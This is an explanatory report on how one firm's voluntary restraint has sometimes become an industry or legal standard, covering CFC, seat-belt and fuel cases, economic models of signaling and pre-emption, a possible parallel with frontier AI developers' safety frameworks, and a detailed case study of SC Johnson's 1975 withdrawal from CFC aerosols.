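# When one firm's self-restraint became an industry or legal standard, and whether frontier AI could repeat it

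## How one firm's restraint can become a standard

Companies sometimes stop a legal, profitable practice, or give away a right they could have charged for, before any law requires them to. Sometimes competitors follow, and sometimes a government later requires it. Economists, historians and lawyers have studied these cases mostly in environmental protection and product safety. AI companies have faced similar choices since 2019.

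Self-restraint means a firm gives up a lawful and profitable practice, or a legal right such as a patent, when nothing requires it to. The first mover is the firm that does this before its rivals. Overcompliance is a wider term for doing more than the law requires at the time, whether or not the firm gives anything up.

### The historical cases

The best-known first moves date from 1959 to 1997.

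| Year | First mover | Move | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Volvo | Introduced the three-point seat belt and let rivals use the patent | The US required shoulder belts in the front of new cars from 1968; the Australian state of Victoria made belt-wearing compulsory in 1970 |
| 1975 | SC Johnson, a US maker of household sprays | Took CFCs out of its spray cans | US agencies banned CFC propellants in 1978 |
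| 1988 | DuPont, the largest CFC producer | Announced that it would stop making CFCs | Governments agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out completely |
| 1989 | Arco, a Los Angeles oil company | Sold a cleaner-burning gasoline for older cars | California adopted strict statewide gasoline rules in 1991, in force from 1996 |
| 1991 | B&Q, a British home-improvement chain | Pledged to buy wood only from well-managed forests | Environmental groups, retailers and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 |
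| 1996 | Unilever, a major buyer of fish | Pledged to buy only sustainably caught fish | Unilever and the conservation group WWF founded the Marine Stewardship Council in 1997 |
| 1997 | BP | Broke with other oil companies by accepting the case for action on climate change | Shell left the industry's main lobby against emission limits in 1998; the lobby closed in 2002 |

The dates show only the order of events. The first firm to act may have caused the wider change, anticipated it, or responded to the same public alarm as everyone else.

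Two of the cases concern chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them useful for propelling sprays, cooling refrigerators and expanding plastic foam. The same stability lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and thinning it leads to more skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published this mechanism in 1974.

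Governments responded with a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The United States and 22 other countries signed it in September 1987, according to *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. In London in June 1990 the parties replaced that cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved the CFC deadline up to January 1, 1996. The United States had already restricted CFCs in spray cans in March 1978, when EPA and two other agencies banned CFC propellants, although manufacturers could still use CFCs in aerosols as solvents or active ingredients.

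### What self-restraint is not

A firm that drops a harmful practice because doing so saves money has given nothing up. Around 1990, many American executives announced that they would go "beyond compliance" with environmental rules. In *Beyond Compliance*, Rome (2020) describes manufacturers who set out to produce less waste per unit of output. Waste is material a factory has paid for, so much of this would have made sense without an environmental motive. The economist Thomas Lyon found the wave of voluntary programs puzzling, because firms had usually sought laws that raised their rivals' costs and now seemed to be raising their own. One explanation he considers in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* is that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so reducing it also cuts costs. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008) examine,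 among other questions, whether firms do sacrifice earnings for the environment.

Early compliance is harder to tell apart from restraint. A refrigerator maker that gave up CFCs in 1993 knew that the Copenhagen deadline was less than three years away, so it was choosing when to take on a cost it would face anyway. But a law can be likely for years before it is certain, and several of the first movers in the table acted during such a period. Some firms restrain themselves to prevent or weaken a law they expect (pre-emption by voluntary action). This still counts as self-restraint because no law binds them yet, but the public may end up with a weaker rule than it would otherwise have got.

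Giving away a technology is only sometimes self-restraint. Adobe released its PDF document format in 1993 and later submitted it to the International Organization for Standardization, which completed the standard in 2008 (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*). Adobe also sold software for making PDFs and stood to gain if everyone used them. A company that waives a patent it could have enforced does give up something of value, so it meets the definition of self-restraint. But its rivals can gain by using the technology, as a carmaker does when it adopts a free seat-belt design that makes its cars better. A chemical company that follows a competitor out of a market loses sales. The quick spread of a waived patent is therefore weak evidence that a costly withdrawal would spread too.

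### Five routes from one firm to a standard

A practice can spread from one firm to the rest of its industry in five ways: rivals copy it, large buyers demand it, a private body writes it into a standard, governments adopt it in a law or treaty, or courts come to treat it as the reasonable care expected of everyone.

Rivals can copy a firm's restraint without any institution being involved. They follow because customers, recruits or reporters have begun to ask why they have not. Shell followed BP in this way when it left the oil industry's climate lobby a year after BP had. Rivals can also stop whenever the pressure fades.

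Large buyers have more leverage because a supplier that refuses their terms loses the order. In 1999 Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, said it would give preference to certified wood. Governments are also large buyers. In April 1993 the EPA proposed that federal agencies change their contracting practices to minimize purchases of goods containing ozone-depleting chemicals.

A private standard is a set of requirements that a non-governmental body writes and checks, and that buyers may demand of suppliers. The Marine Stewardship Council, for example, turned Unilever's pledge about its own fish into criteria under which any fishery could apply for certification. Such a standard outlasts one company's enthusiasm, but it applies only to firms that want the label or sell to someone who does.

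Legislation and treaties cover firms that would never have restrained themselves voluntarily. Arco began selling a cleaner gasoline in 1989, and California's 1991 gasoline rules applied to every refiner selling in the state.

### Voluntary practice in the courts

Courts can spread a practice without a new statute. A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less than reasonable care, and what other firms do is evidence of what is reasonable. In the leading American case, that evidence came largely from one company.

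In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale hit them off New Jersey. Each lost a barge. The day before the gale, the weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast two forecasts, the second worse than the first. Four other tows had taken shelter after the first. The masters of the two tugs heard neither, because the only radios aboard were their personal sets, which were broken.

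In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable even though coastal carriers had not generally supplied their tugs with radios. He wrote that "one line alone did it." Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence but denied that it is ever the measure of it, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Where some operators had thought a radio necessary, a court could conclude that they were right and the others careless.

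Hand wrote that there was no custom at all, since some tugs had radios and some did not. Later accounts tend to make the case starker; Hurwitz and Lu, for instance, describe an industry custom of sailing without radios, which Hand overrode. In Hand's account, a small minority's use of radios helped to show that the precaution was sensible and available, which is a more useful precedent for a first mover than a court overriding a custom. But the facts were unusually favorable. A radio cost little and worked reasonably well, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have put in had he received a report like the second one. A company that abandons a profitable product gives a court a much less useful comparison, because its rivals can reply that matching it would have meant giving up a business rather than buying a radio.

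Voluntary standards have a real but limited role in modern court decisions. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases involving technology and found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favor, and that failing to comply is rarely enough to lose it. Judges treat a company's internal policies as relevant but not decisive. A later standard can help show that a safer design was feasible, but a Mississippi court declined to infer from an engineering standard published in 1975 what the industry widely knew in 1974. The sample is fairly small, and Hurwitz and Lu used ChatGPT to look for patterns in it, so the survey is more useful for learning which arguments are made than for estimating how often each side wins.

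An analysis on the legal website Lawfare gives such evidence slightly more weight, stating that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. The two positions are compatible, since even strong evidence can be outweighed. For AI, Hurwitz and Lu expect standards to enter lawsuits mainly through expert witnesses and arguments about what was feasible. Custom persuades judges partly because it reflects accumulated experience, which a new industry has little of.

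### Why the question matters for AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can restrain itself by withholding a model, delaying training of the next one, or adopting safeguards that make its product slower or less useful than a competitor's.

Many of these companies have also published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The California statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework,"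 according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

One AI company's voluntary practice has already spread to its rivals and into law, but it is less clear how much restraint came with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

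A developer gives up more by delaying a model than by publishing a policy. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company was delaying training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would, among other things, require outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the speed of development. He presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps toward following such a law voluntarily, openly trying to turn one firm's practice into legislation.

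### The replacement argument

One objection to self-restraint is that if one firm holds back, rivals take its customers and the harm continues. Suppose a company makes a fifth of all units of a harmful product and then stops. If rivals pick up nine-tenths of its lost sales, total output falls by only 2 percent. If the rivals' product also does 25 percent more harm per unit than the company's did, total harm rises by about 2 percent, even though the company gave up its sales.

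Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version of that first safety framework, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. A company has an evident interest in believing this argument, since it justifies continuing to develop AI. That is a reason to check the argument's premises, though it does not make them false.

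Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a trap in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all held back.

Amodei's reply is what he calls a "Race to the Top." In the November essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became more interested in a practice once a few candidates had mentioned it. He is recalling his own company's influence and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled people are scarce. He concedes that a company has more influence on others when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Any restraint that made a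 developer lose its lead would therefore also weaken its example.

In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded outside evaluators whether or not other firms did. But he held that one firm's example would not be enough to set common limits on the rate of progress, which would need coordination across the industry and, beyond that, between governments. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown in AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

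The disagreement comes down to how fully and quickly rivals can fill the gap a restrained company leaves, and how soon one of the five routes begins to bind them. Both vary by industry. Rivals are slow to fill the gap when the company holds a patent or a dominant share of production, but not when they are only a few months behind it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Any claim that a first mover changed its industry depends on what would have happened if the firm had not acted, which nobody observes directly.

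An economic model can show that a firm would gain from a stricter rule under stated assumptions, which makes a self-interested motive at least coherent. Showing that a real firm had that motive requires evidence from its records.

Letters, minutes, speeches and press releases show the order of events and the motives executives stated. The order can disprove a claim of influence, since a company cannot have inspired a law passed before it acted. Stated motives deserve more suspicion, because a chief executive has reason to present a profitable decision to the public as a principled one, and may do the reverse with shareholders.

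Statistical studies measure average effects across many firms. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) reviewed the research in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* and concluded that mandatory rules typically improve environmental performance strongly, while voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to achieve much. That should lower expectations for any given pledge, though an average would hide a rare pledge with large effects. Firms that volunteer also differ from those that do not, often because they were already cleaner, and a study that does not correct for this will attribute existing differences to the pledge.

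Experiments address that problem by assigning people to conditions at random, so researchers can tell what caused a difference in behavior. But the setting is artificial. Students who give up a few dollars in a laboratory game may follow a generous first player for reasons that would matter little to the board of an oil company.

None of these methods corrects for a badly chosen set of cases. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from the successes that people remember, and the table is open to it because each case was included only because something followed the firm's restraint. A firm that gave up a profitable practice and lost the business to its rivals would also have been a first mover, but historians would be far less likely to write about it.

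## What economic models predict about firms that welcome stricter rules

A firm that restrains itself takes on a cost that its rivals avoid. It may hope to recover that cost through a law that makes its rivals pay too. Or it may be trying to prevent a law, because complying would cost more than voluntary restraint. Economists have modeled both strategies, and the models make opposite predictions about whether a first mover wants regulation.

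### Raising rivals' costs

A rule that costs a firm money can still raise its profit if it costs competitors more, because the competitors' higher costs push up the market price. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones fail. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss. A rival cuts its output when its costs rise, so the large firm can raise its price or gain market share at once, even if the rival stays in business. The tools they listed included a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator," and an industry-wide wage contract, which costs small labor-intensive firms more than large mechanized ones.

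In a model of one dominant firm and many small ones, the dominant firm profits from a stricter rule if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $3 to everyone else's. If the market price then rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra $1 on each unit it sells. If many buyers stop buying the product when its price goes up, the price rises less and the gain may disappear.

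Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to government rules and found that the effect depends heavily on which costs rise. In a competitive market, the price follows the cost of the most expensive units that buyers still need. A rule that burdens those units raises the price every seller receives. If it burdens only a rival's cheapest production, it hurts the rival but leaves the price unchanged. A rule can benefit all the firms it covers if it adds more to the cost of the most expensive units than to the average cost. It then acts like a cartel, reducing output in a way that no competitive firm would have chosen alone.

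A rule can enrich some producers and correct a real market failure at the same time, so a company's profit from an environmental law is poor evidence that the law was bad. It is safer to rule out raising rivals' costs as a motive when the company could not plausibly have profited from doing so.

These models don't explain self-restraint, because a company that wants a stricter rule could lobby for it and keep selling the dirty product until the rule passes.

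### Early action as a signal

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, argued that a firm may have reason to act before a rule exists because the government does not know what the rule would cost and can learn about this from the firm's behavior. His model has two firms and two periods. Both firms use a dirty technology that harms the public. A clean technology does no harm but costs more to run, and one firm, the leader, can run it more cheaply than its rival.

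1. Chance determines whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive. Both firms find out which; the government knows only the odds.
2. The leader chooses the clean or the dirty technology for the first period, and the government sees its choice. The rival stays dirty, since it has nothing to gain from a stricter rule. Both firms sell their output and collect their profits.
3. The government revises its estimate of the cost and decides whether to require the clean technology.
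4. The firms compete for a second period. If the government has not acted, both use the dirty technology, including a leader that was clean in the first period.

The leader takes on the higher cost of the clean technology early in order to get the rule, and switches back if the rule is not passed. Denicolò assumes that switching back is possible. If it were not, moving early would be riskier, because the leader could be left with the higher cost and no rule.

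Four conditions must hold for this to happen. First, the leader must gain from the rule even after paying its own higher costs. In the model it gains whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so the government cannot simply ask the firms about the cost. The leader would always call the technology affordable, and the rival would always call it ruinous. Second, the rule must be worth having only if the technology is cheap, since otherwise learning the cost would not change the government's decision. Third, the government must start out doubtful enough that it would not regulate without new evidence. Fourth, profits under the rule must weigh enough to repay what the leader gives up in the first period. Denicolò calls these conditions restrictive.

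### A worked example

He illustrated the model with Cournot competition, the textbook case in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the total determines the price. Demand is p = 1 − X, where p is the price and X is the two firms' combined output. Each firm then produces (1 − 2 × its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost) ÷ 3, and its profit is the square of its output. The dirty technology costs nothing to run. Suppose the clean one costs the leader 1/8 per unit and the rival 3/8.

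| Situation | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirty | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Leader clean, rival dirty | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.141 |
| Both clean under a rule | 0.500 | 0.141 | 0.016 |
| Both clean under a rule, but with equal costs of 1/8 | 0.417 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

Moving alone lowers the leader's profit by 0.0486 (from 0.1111 to 0.0625), and its rival picks up some of the business. Under the rule, the leader earns 0.0295 more than when both firms were dirty. Moving first is therefore profitable only if the period under the rule has more than about 1.65 times the weight of the first period (0.0486 ÷ 0.0295). A period's weight depends on how long it lasts and how heavily the firm discounts the future. Without discounting, the rule would have to last about 20 months for every year the leader spent alone.

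The last row of the table shows that the leader needs a cost advantage to gain from the rule. If both firms can run the clean technology at 1/8, the leader earns 0.085 under the rule, less than the 0.111 it started with. Salop and Scheffman's condition gives the same answer. Clean production costs the leader 0.125, and the price rises by 0.167 if the rival's costs are higher but by only 0.083 if they are equal. Under these assumptions about demand, the leader gains only if its cost advantage over its rival is larger than its own cost of going clean.

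An established firm may welcome a rule that gives it no cost advantage, provided the rule keeps rivals out of the market. In a second example, Denicolò gave both firms the same costs but made the newcomer pay a fixed sum to enter. If that sum is 0.1, the newcomer enters when there is no rule, because it would earn 0.111 before paying the entry fee. If a rule requires clean production, which costs 1/8 per unit, the newcomer would earn only 0.085 and stays out. The incumbent then earns 0.191 as a monopolist, after paying for the clean technology, instead of the 0.111 it would earn by sharing the market.

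### When the signal misleads

Early adoption does not prove that a rule is affordable, since the clean technology in the example above is the expensive version. Denicolò's cheap version costs the leader nothing and the rival 1/4, so the leader gives up no profit by moving early. It then earns 0.174 under the rule.

As long as the second period weighs less than 1.65 times the first, only a leader with the cheap version moves, and the government can trust what it sees. Above that weight, a leader with the expensive version would also be willing to move if a rule were certain to follow. The government knows this and can no longer treat early adoption as proof. In the outcome that Denicolò finds most reasonable, the leader with the expensive version imitates the other some of the time, and the government regulates only some of the time when it sees a firm move. (In another possible outcome the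 government ignores early adoption, and so no firm bothers with it.)

An illustrative example using his formulas shows how much this can matter. Each unit of dirty output does 0.177 of harm. The rule then raises social welfare by about 0.045 if the technology is cheap and lowers it by the same amount if it is expensive, because output falls and consumers pay more than the cleaner air is worth. The government initially sees a one-in-four chance that the technology is cheap, and the second period counts 3.3 times as much as the first. Under these assumptions, a leader with the expensive version moves early one time in three, and the government responds with a rule to half the early moves it sees. It therefore imposes a rule in a quarter of all cases, and half of those rules leave society worse off.

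On average the good and bad rules cancel out, so the public gets no net benefit from regulation in the second period, even though the government cares only about the general good and reasons correctly from what it knows. Lyon had been more hopeful in the magazine Regulation (2003). He argued that signaling would benefit society so long as policymakers weighed the environment, profits and prices evenly, and he saw the danger in officials who favored a domestic firm. Denicolò's result means that even-handed policymakers are not enough when firms have a strong reason to imitate. Environmental rules often last for decades and a firm may be ahead for only a few years, so a weight above the 1.65 threshold would not be unusual. The threshold depends on the set-up, though. In Denicolò's example with a potential entrant, which compares unit costs of 1/8 and 1/4, imitation begins only at 3.71.

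Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* also models companies that act voluntarily to obtain rules that keep out new competitors, and finds that the result is not always harmful. The regulator gets a more accurate estimate of the cost and a credible commitment from the company to keep producing. The model could also explain why complying with environmental rules often costs less than forecast. If only companies with low costs install the equipment, regulators will later observe low costs.

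A company that can comply cheaply may still prefer to keep quiet about it. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, argues that larger voluntary efforts do more to reduce the risk of regulation but reveal the firm's low costs, which could make it a target for strict enforcement if a law passes anyway. A firm that regulators can't distinguish from the rest of its industry keeps the chance of lenient treatment. Maxwell and Denicolò disagree about who bears the extra strictness. Revealing low costs can be profitable if the whole industry has to meet the tougher requirement, but it is a mistake if inspectors apply that requirement only to firms they know can afford it.

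### Restraint that prevents or weakens a law

In the pre-emption models, companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built their model around the cost of political action. Identical firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organize and lobby for more. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the pressure from each side determines how strict the law is. The firms then compete in the market.

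Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers, and lobbying for it would cost them 4 in time and money. A voluntary pollution cut worth 6 would leave them as well off as lobbying successfully for the law. The firms have to offer somewhat more than that, because consumers could accept the cut and then lobby for the rest from a better starting position. Consumers who don't lobby therefore end up better off than if the firms had done nothing and the law had passed. Pollution may be higher than under the law, but they have saved the time and money they would have spent lobbying. The firms avoid both the stricter law and the expense of opposing it.

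This favorable result assumes that lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works, and that the voluntary cut is binding, for instance because it is built into a factory. The second assumption seems more doubtful. If the cut were not binding, a company could drop its promise once the public had lost interest and still get the benefit of pre-emption.

How much firms restrain themselves depends on how hard it is for consumers to organize. If organizing is very hard, firms face no threat and do nothing. As it becomes easier, firms have to offer more, and Maxwell and his co-authors found that toxic releases were lower in American states with more conservation-group members. But if organizing becomes too easy, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, and voluntary action can stop. The researchers therefore warned that public subsidies for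 consumer advocates could backfire.

Each firm would also prefer its competitors to make the cuts, since pre-emption protects the whole industry whichever firms make them. Firms pre-empt more easily when they coordinate, which in the model is a reason for antitrust law to let them. In *Regulation*, Lyon gives the example of Responsible Care, the program that American chemical manufacturers created after toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Every member of the trade association had to join, and one aim was to forestall government intervention. Pre-emption explains less well why a single company would act alone, unless its own contribution is large enough to determine whether the law passes.

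A lone firm can still influence a law that is already on its way. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms whose products differ in quality, which can include environmental quality, and a regulator about to set a minimum standard. If the better firm can commit to a quality level before the standard is set, the regulator sets a weaker one and social welfare falls. Like the leader in Denicolò's model, this firm exceeds the legal minimum and may win praise for it, but it makes the law weaker rather than stricter. The effects differ because Denicolò's government learns something about costs, whereas this regulator has to work around a choice the firm has already made. Long delays between passing a law and writing the detailed rules make this outcome more likely, because they give the leader time to commit.

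Lyon and Maxwell (1999), in *Corporate environmental strategies as tools to influence regulation*, found that preventing a law does less harm than softening one. Preventing a law saves enough in political costs to outweigh the weaker environmental performance. Softening one raises company profits, but by less than the value of the environmental quality lost.

### Who gains from the rule and who pays

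Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, studied cases including the Montreal Protocol and concluded that environmental regulation works best when it gives the regulated firms a tangible benefit. They called such situations "Stiglerian," after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own advantage. The firms lobby for the rule, its costs are spread thinly over many people, and it tends to last. In "Olsonian" situations, named for Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organize better than large ones, a few firms bear the cost of a rule that benefits the broader public. Those firms fight harder than the beneficiaries, so the rule is unstable. Oye and Maxwell propose compensating them.

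The rule in the worked example has features of both. The leader gains 0.030, so it has good reason to defend the rule. Consumers pay a 50% higher price, a cost spread over many buyers. But the rival loses 0.095, more than three times what the leader gains, and is likely to oppose the rule.

If firms could simply buy political influence, the leader would not get its rule. Salop and colleagues considered a system in which a rule's supporters must pay at least as much as its opponents would pay to stop it, and found that the winning rule maximizes the industry's total profit. Here the leader's rule would reduce total profit from 0.222 to 0.156. Denicolò's leader gets its rule only because the government counts the harm from pollution and treats early adoption as evidence about cost. His account is therefore more convincing where officials wanted to act but were unsure what was feasible than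 where they mainly responded to pressure.

### Telling the two strategies apart

The models differ most clearly on lobbying. A signaling firm welcomes a stricter law and may campaign for it, as Arco did in California against the position of its own trade association. A firm engaged in pre-emption wants no law at all. Lobbying for *a* law is weaker evidence of signaling than lobbying for a strict one, because a company that thinks legislation is inevitable may support it to shape it. Lyon noted that an Alcoa executive, describing the aluminum company's decision to testify for mandatory climate legislation, stressed that the law should give credit for emission cuts already made. Alcoa had cut its own emissions by 22.5 percent by then.

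The distribution of costs among firms is harder to disguise. Signaling requires a first mover that can meet the rule at lower cost than its competitors or that the rule protects from new entrants, whereas pre-emption works even among identical firms that would all lose from the law. The relevant evidence is the patents, plants and research the company already had when it began to support the rule, and later changes in market share. In the worked example, the leader's share rises from half the market to three-quarters. If a company called for a rule and then lost market share to its competitors, the signaling model would have difficulty explaining its support unless the company had misjudged its position.

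Whether a law follows is a less conclusive test than the other two. A signal should lead to regulation, and successful pre-emption should prevent it. But pre-emption can fail, or it can succeed only in making the law less strict. Companies also prepare for laws they expect. Lutz and colleagues, whom Denicolò quotes on this point, examined the American appliance-efficiency law of 1987 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. In both cases, firms had exceeded the existing requirements before Congress tightened them, and it was hard to say whether they were trying to influence the new standards or only preparing for them.

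## SC Johnson and the US ban on CFC aerosols, 1974 to 1978

By the time federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in March 1978, American use of the propellants had fallen by about two-fifths. SC Johnson, also known as Johnson Wax, describes its decision to stop using them as costly and unpopular with competitors. Federal records from the period support parts of that account but suggest SC Johnson gave up less than many other manufacturers would have.

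### From the ozone paper to the ban

On November 20, 1974, five months after Molina and Rowland's paper appeared, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFC propellants. In January 1975 the government set up a task force drawn from 13 federal bodies to study the question.

The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) concluded that CFC releases were "a legitimate cause for concern." The National Academy of Sciences was already reviewing the science, and the task force recommended that agencies begin writing restrictions if the Academy agreed. Those restrictions could take effect by January 1978. White House press notes in the Ford Library's *Fluorocarbons* folder date these findings to June 12, 1975. Five days later, SC Johnson's chief executive, Sam Johnson, announced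 that the company had removed CFCs from its production lines. NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* lists Oregon as the first state to ban CFC sprays, also in June. Oregon's legislators were almost certainly working on their bill before SC Johnson's announcement, so the company is unlikely to have inspired it.

In the summer of 1975, a national ban was a serious possibility but far from certain. Some people already expected one. In April, a witness had told a Nevada Assembly committee that Congress was considering legislation and should pass it that session (*Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes*, 1975). But on July 10 the CPSC announced that it had rejected the NRDC's petition by three votes to two, because the task force had advised waiting for the Academy. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, suspected that this advice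 was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that wanted concrete proof of harm first. He also doubted that a ban would survive in court, since judges had recently blocked or delayed measures against lead in gasoline and asbestos waste.

In September 1976 the Academy estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 percent, but found that waiting another two years would do little harm. Federal agencies nevertheless began announcing plans for a ban within a month, according to the policy magazine Resources. Congress had just passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the EPA broad authority over aerosols. In November the CPSC reversed itself and granted the NRDC's petition.

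The agencies proposed a timetable in May 1977 and issued final rules on March 17, 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays by October 15, 1978, and stop filling cans with CFCs by December 15. From April 15, 1979, nobody could ship the cans across state lines. The rules exempted a few uses that the agencies considered essential, such as some asthma inhalers.

### How many spray cans contained CFCs

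Estimates of how common CFC sprays were differ widely. In May 1977 the CPSC said the proposed ban would affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the United States each year. *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* (Singer, 2023) puts the share at about 97 percent at the time of the ban.

The lower estimate is much more credible. Using data from DuPont, the task force had put the share of cans containing CFCs at 50 to 60 percent in 1975, and manufacturers were replacing CFCs over the next two years. Singer may have confused this share with the reduction in CFC use after the 1978 ban. The Federal Register (1993) records that the ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 percent.

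Reliance on CFC propellants varied by type of product. A preliminary estimate in the task force's report attributed 93 percent of CFC propellant releases to personal products, mainly hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and only 3 percent to household products. CFCs produced a fine, nonflammable mist that suited sprays used on the body. Hydrocarbons such as propane and butane were cheap but highly flammable, and the task force advised against them for personal products because a can might act like a blowtorch. Hydrocarbons worked better in water-based products, where the mixture in the can did not burn, and about 85 percent of insecticide sprays already used them.

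### What the decision cost

SC Johnson was therefore in a good position to switch. It made household products and insect sprays, and a company press release says it led the introduction of water-based aerosols in 1955 (SC Johnson, 2007). Neither that release nor the company's fuller account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, gives the share of its cans that contained CFCs.

That share was probably small in the United States by the time of the announcement. Sam Johnson said the company had already removed CFCs from its production lines, and DuPont told the task force that testing a substitute would take one to two years. SC Johnson must therefore either have started well before June 1975 or have had few products left to change.

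The task force also described an unnamed major aerosol producer that had replaced CFCs with hydrocarbons in everything except indoor foggers, fungicide sprays for ornamental plants and dry antiperspirants. The task force's information dated from mid-May or earlier. If the producer was SC Johnson, the company had nearly finished switching a month before its announcement. If it was a competitor, SC Johnson may have been the first to announce a complete withdrawal, but another large company had already replaced most of its CFCs without publicity.

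The replacement gases, propane and isobutane, were cheaper than CFCs. SC Johnson says they were among the cheapest available and that the change ultimately saved it millions of dollars. The company is family-owned and gives no accounts to support the figure, but it is right that the change saved money. The CPSC found that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than those with them. If Sam Johnson expected that saving in 1975, the American part of the switch was not self-restraint, but he may not have known how large the saving would be.

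The company gave up more abroad. It says it left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative ready, and gave up its antiperspirant business in Britain, where it led the market. The 2007 release adds that some of the countries it left required CFCs in aerosols. Neither account gives the sales lost or names any country except Britain. *Aerosol changes* (1975), a short report in The Press, gives some independent evidence that the policy was international. In September 1975, Johnson's Wax in New Zealand was removing CFCs from all but one of its sprays and reformulating the last. The worldwide change therefore continued for at least a few months after the June announcement.

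SC Johnson also had a commercial reason to publicize the decision. Most of its cans used propellants other than CFCs, but consumers who had heard that spray cans damaged the ozone layer might stop buying all of them. Making the difference clear would bring in sales. The company took out full-page advertisements explaining that not every aerosol contained CFCs, and planned a label telling customers to "use with confidence."

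Raising rivals' costs fits less well as a motive. A ban would cost other companies more than SC Johnson. The EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected some of the small firms that filled cans for other companies to go out of business. But furniture polish does not compete with hair spray, so SC Johnson would have gained little from higher costs in the products that used most of the CFCs. In its own accounts, SC Johnson describes asking the industry to follow its lead and does not mention asking the government for a law.

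### How competitors responded

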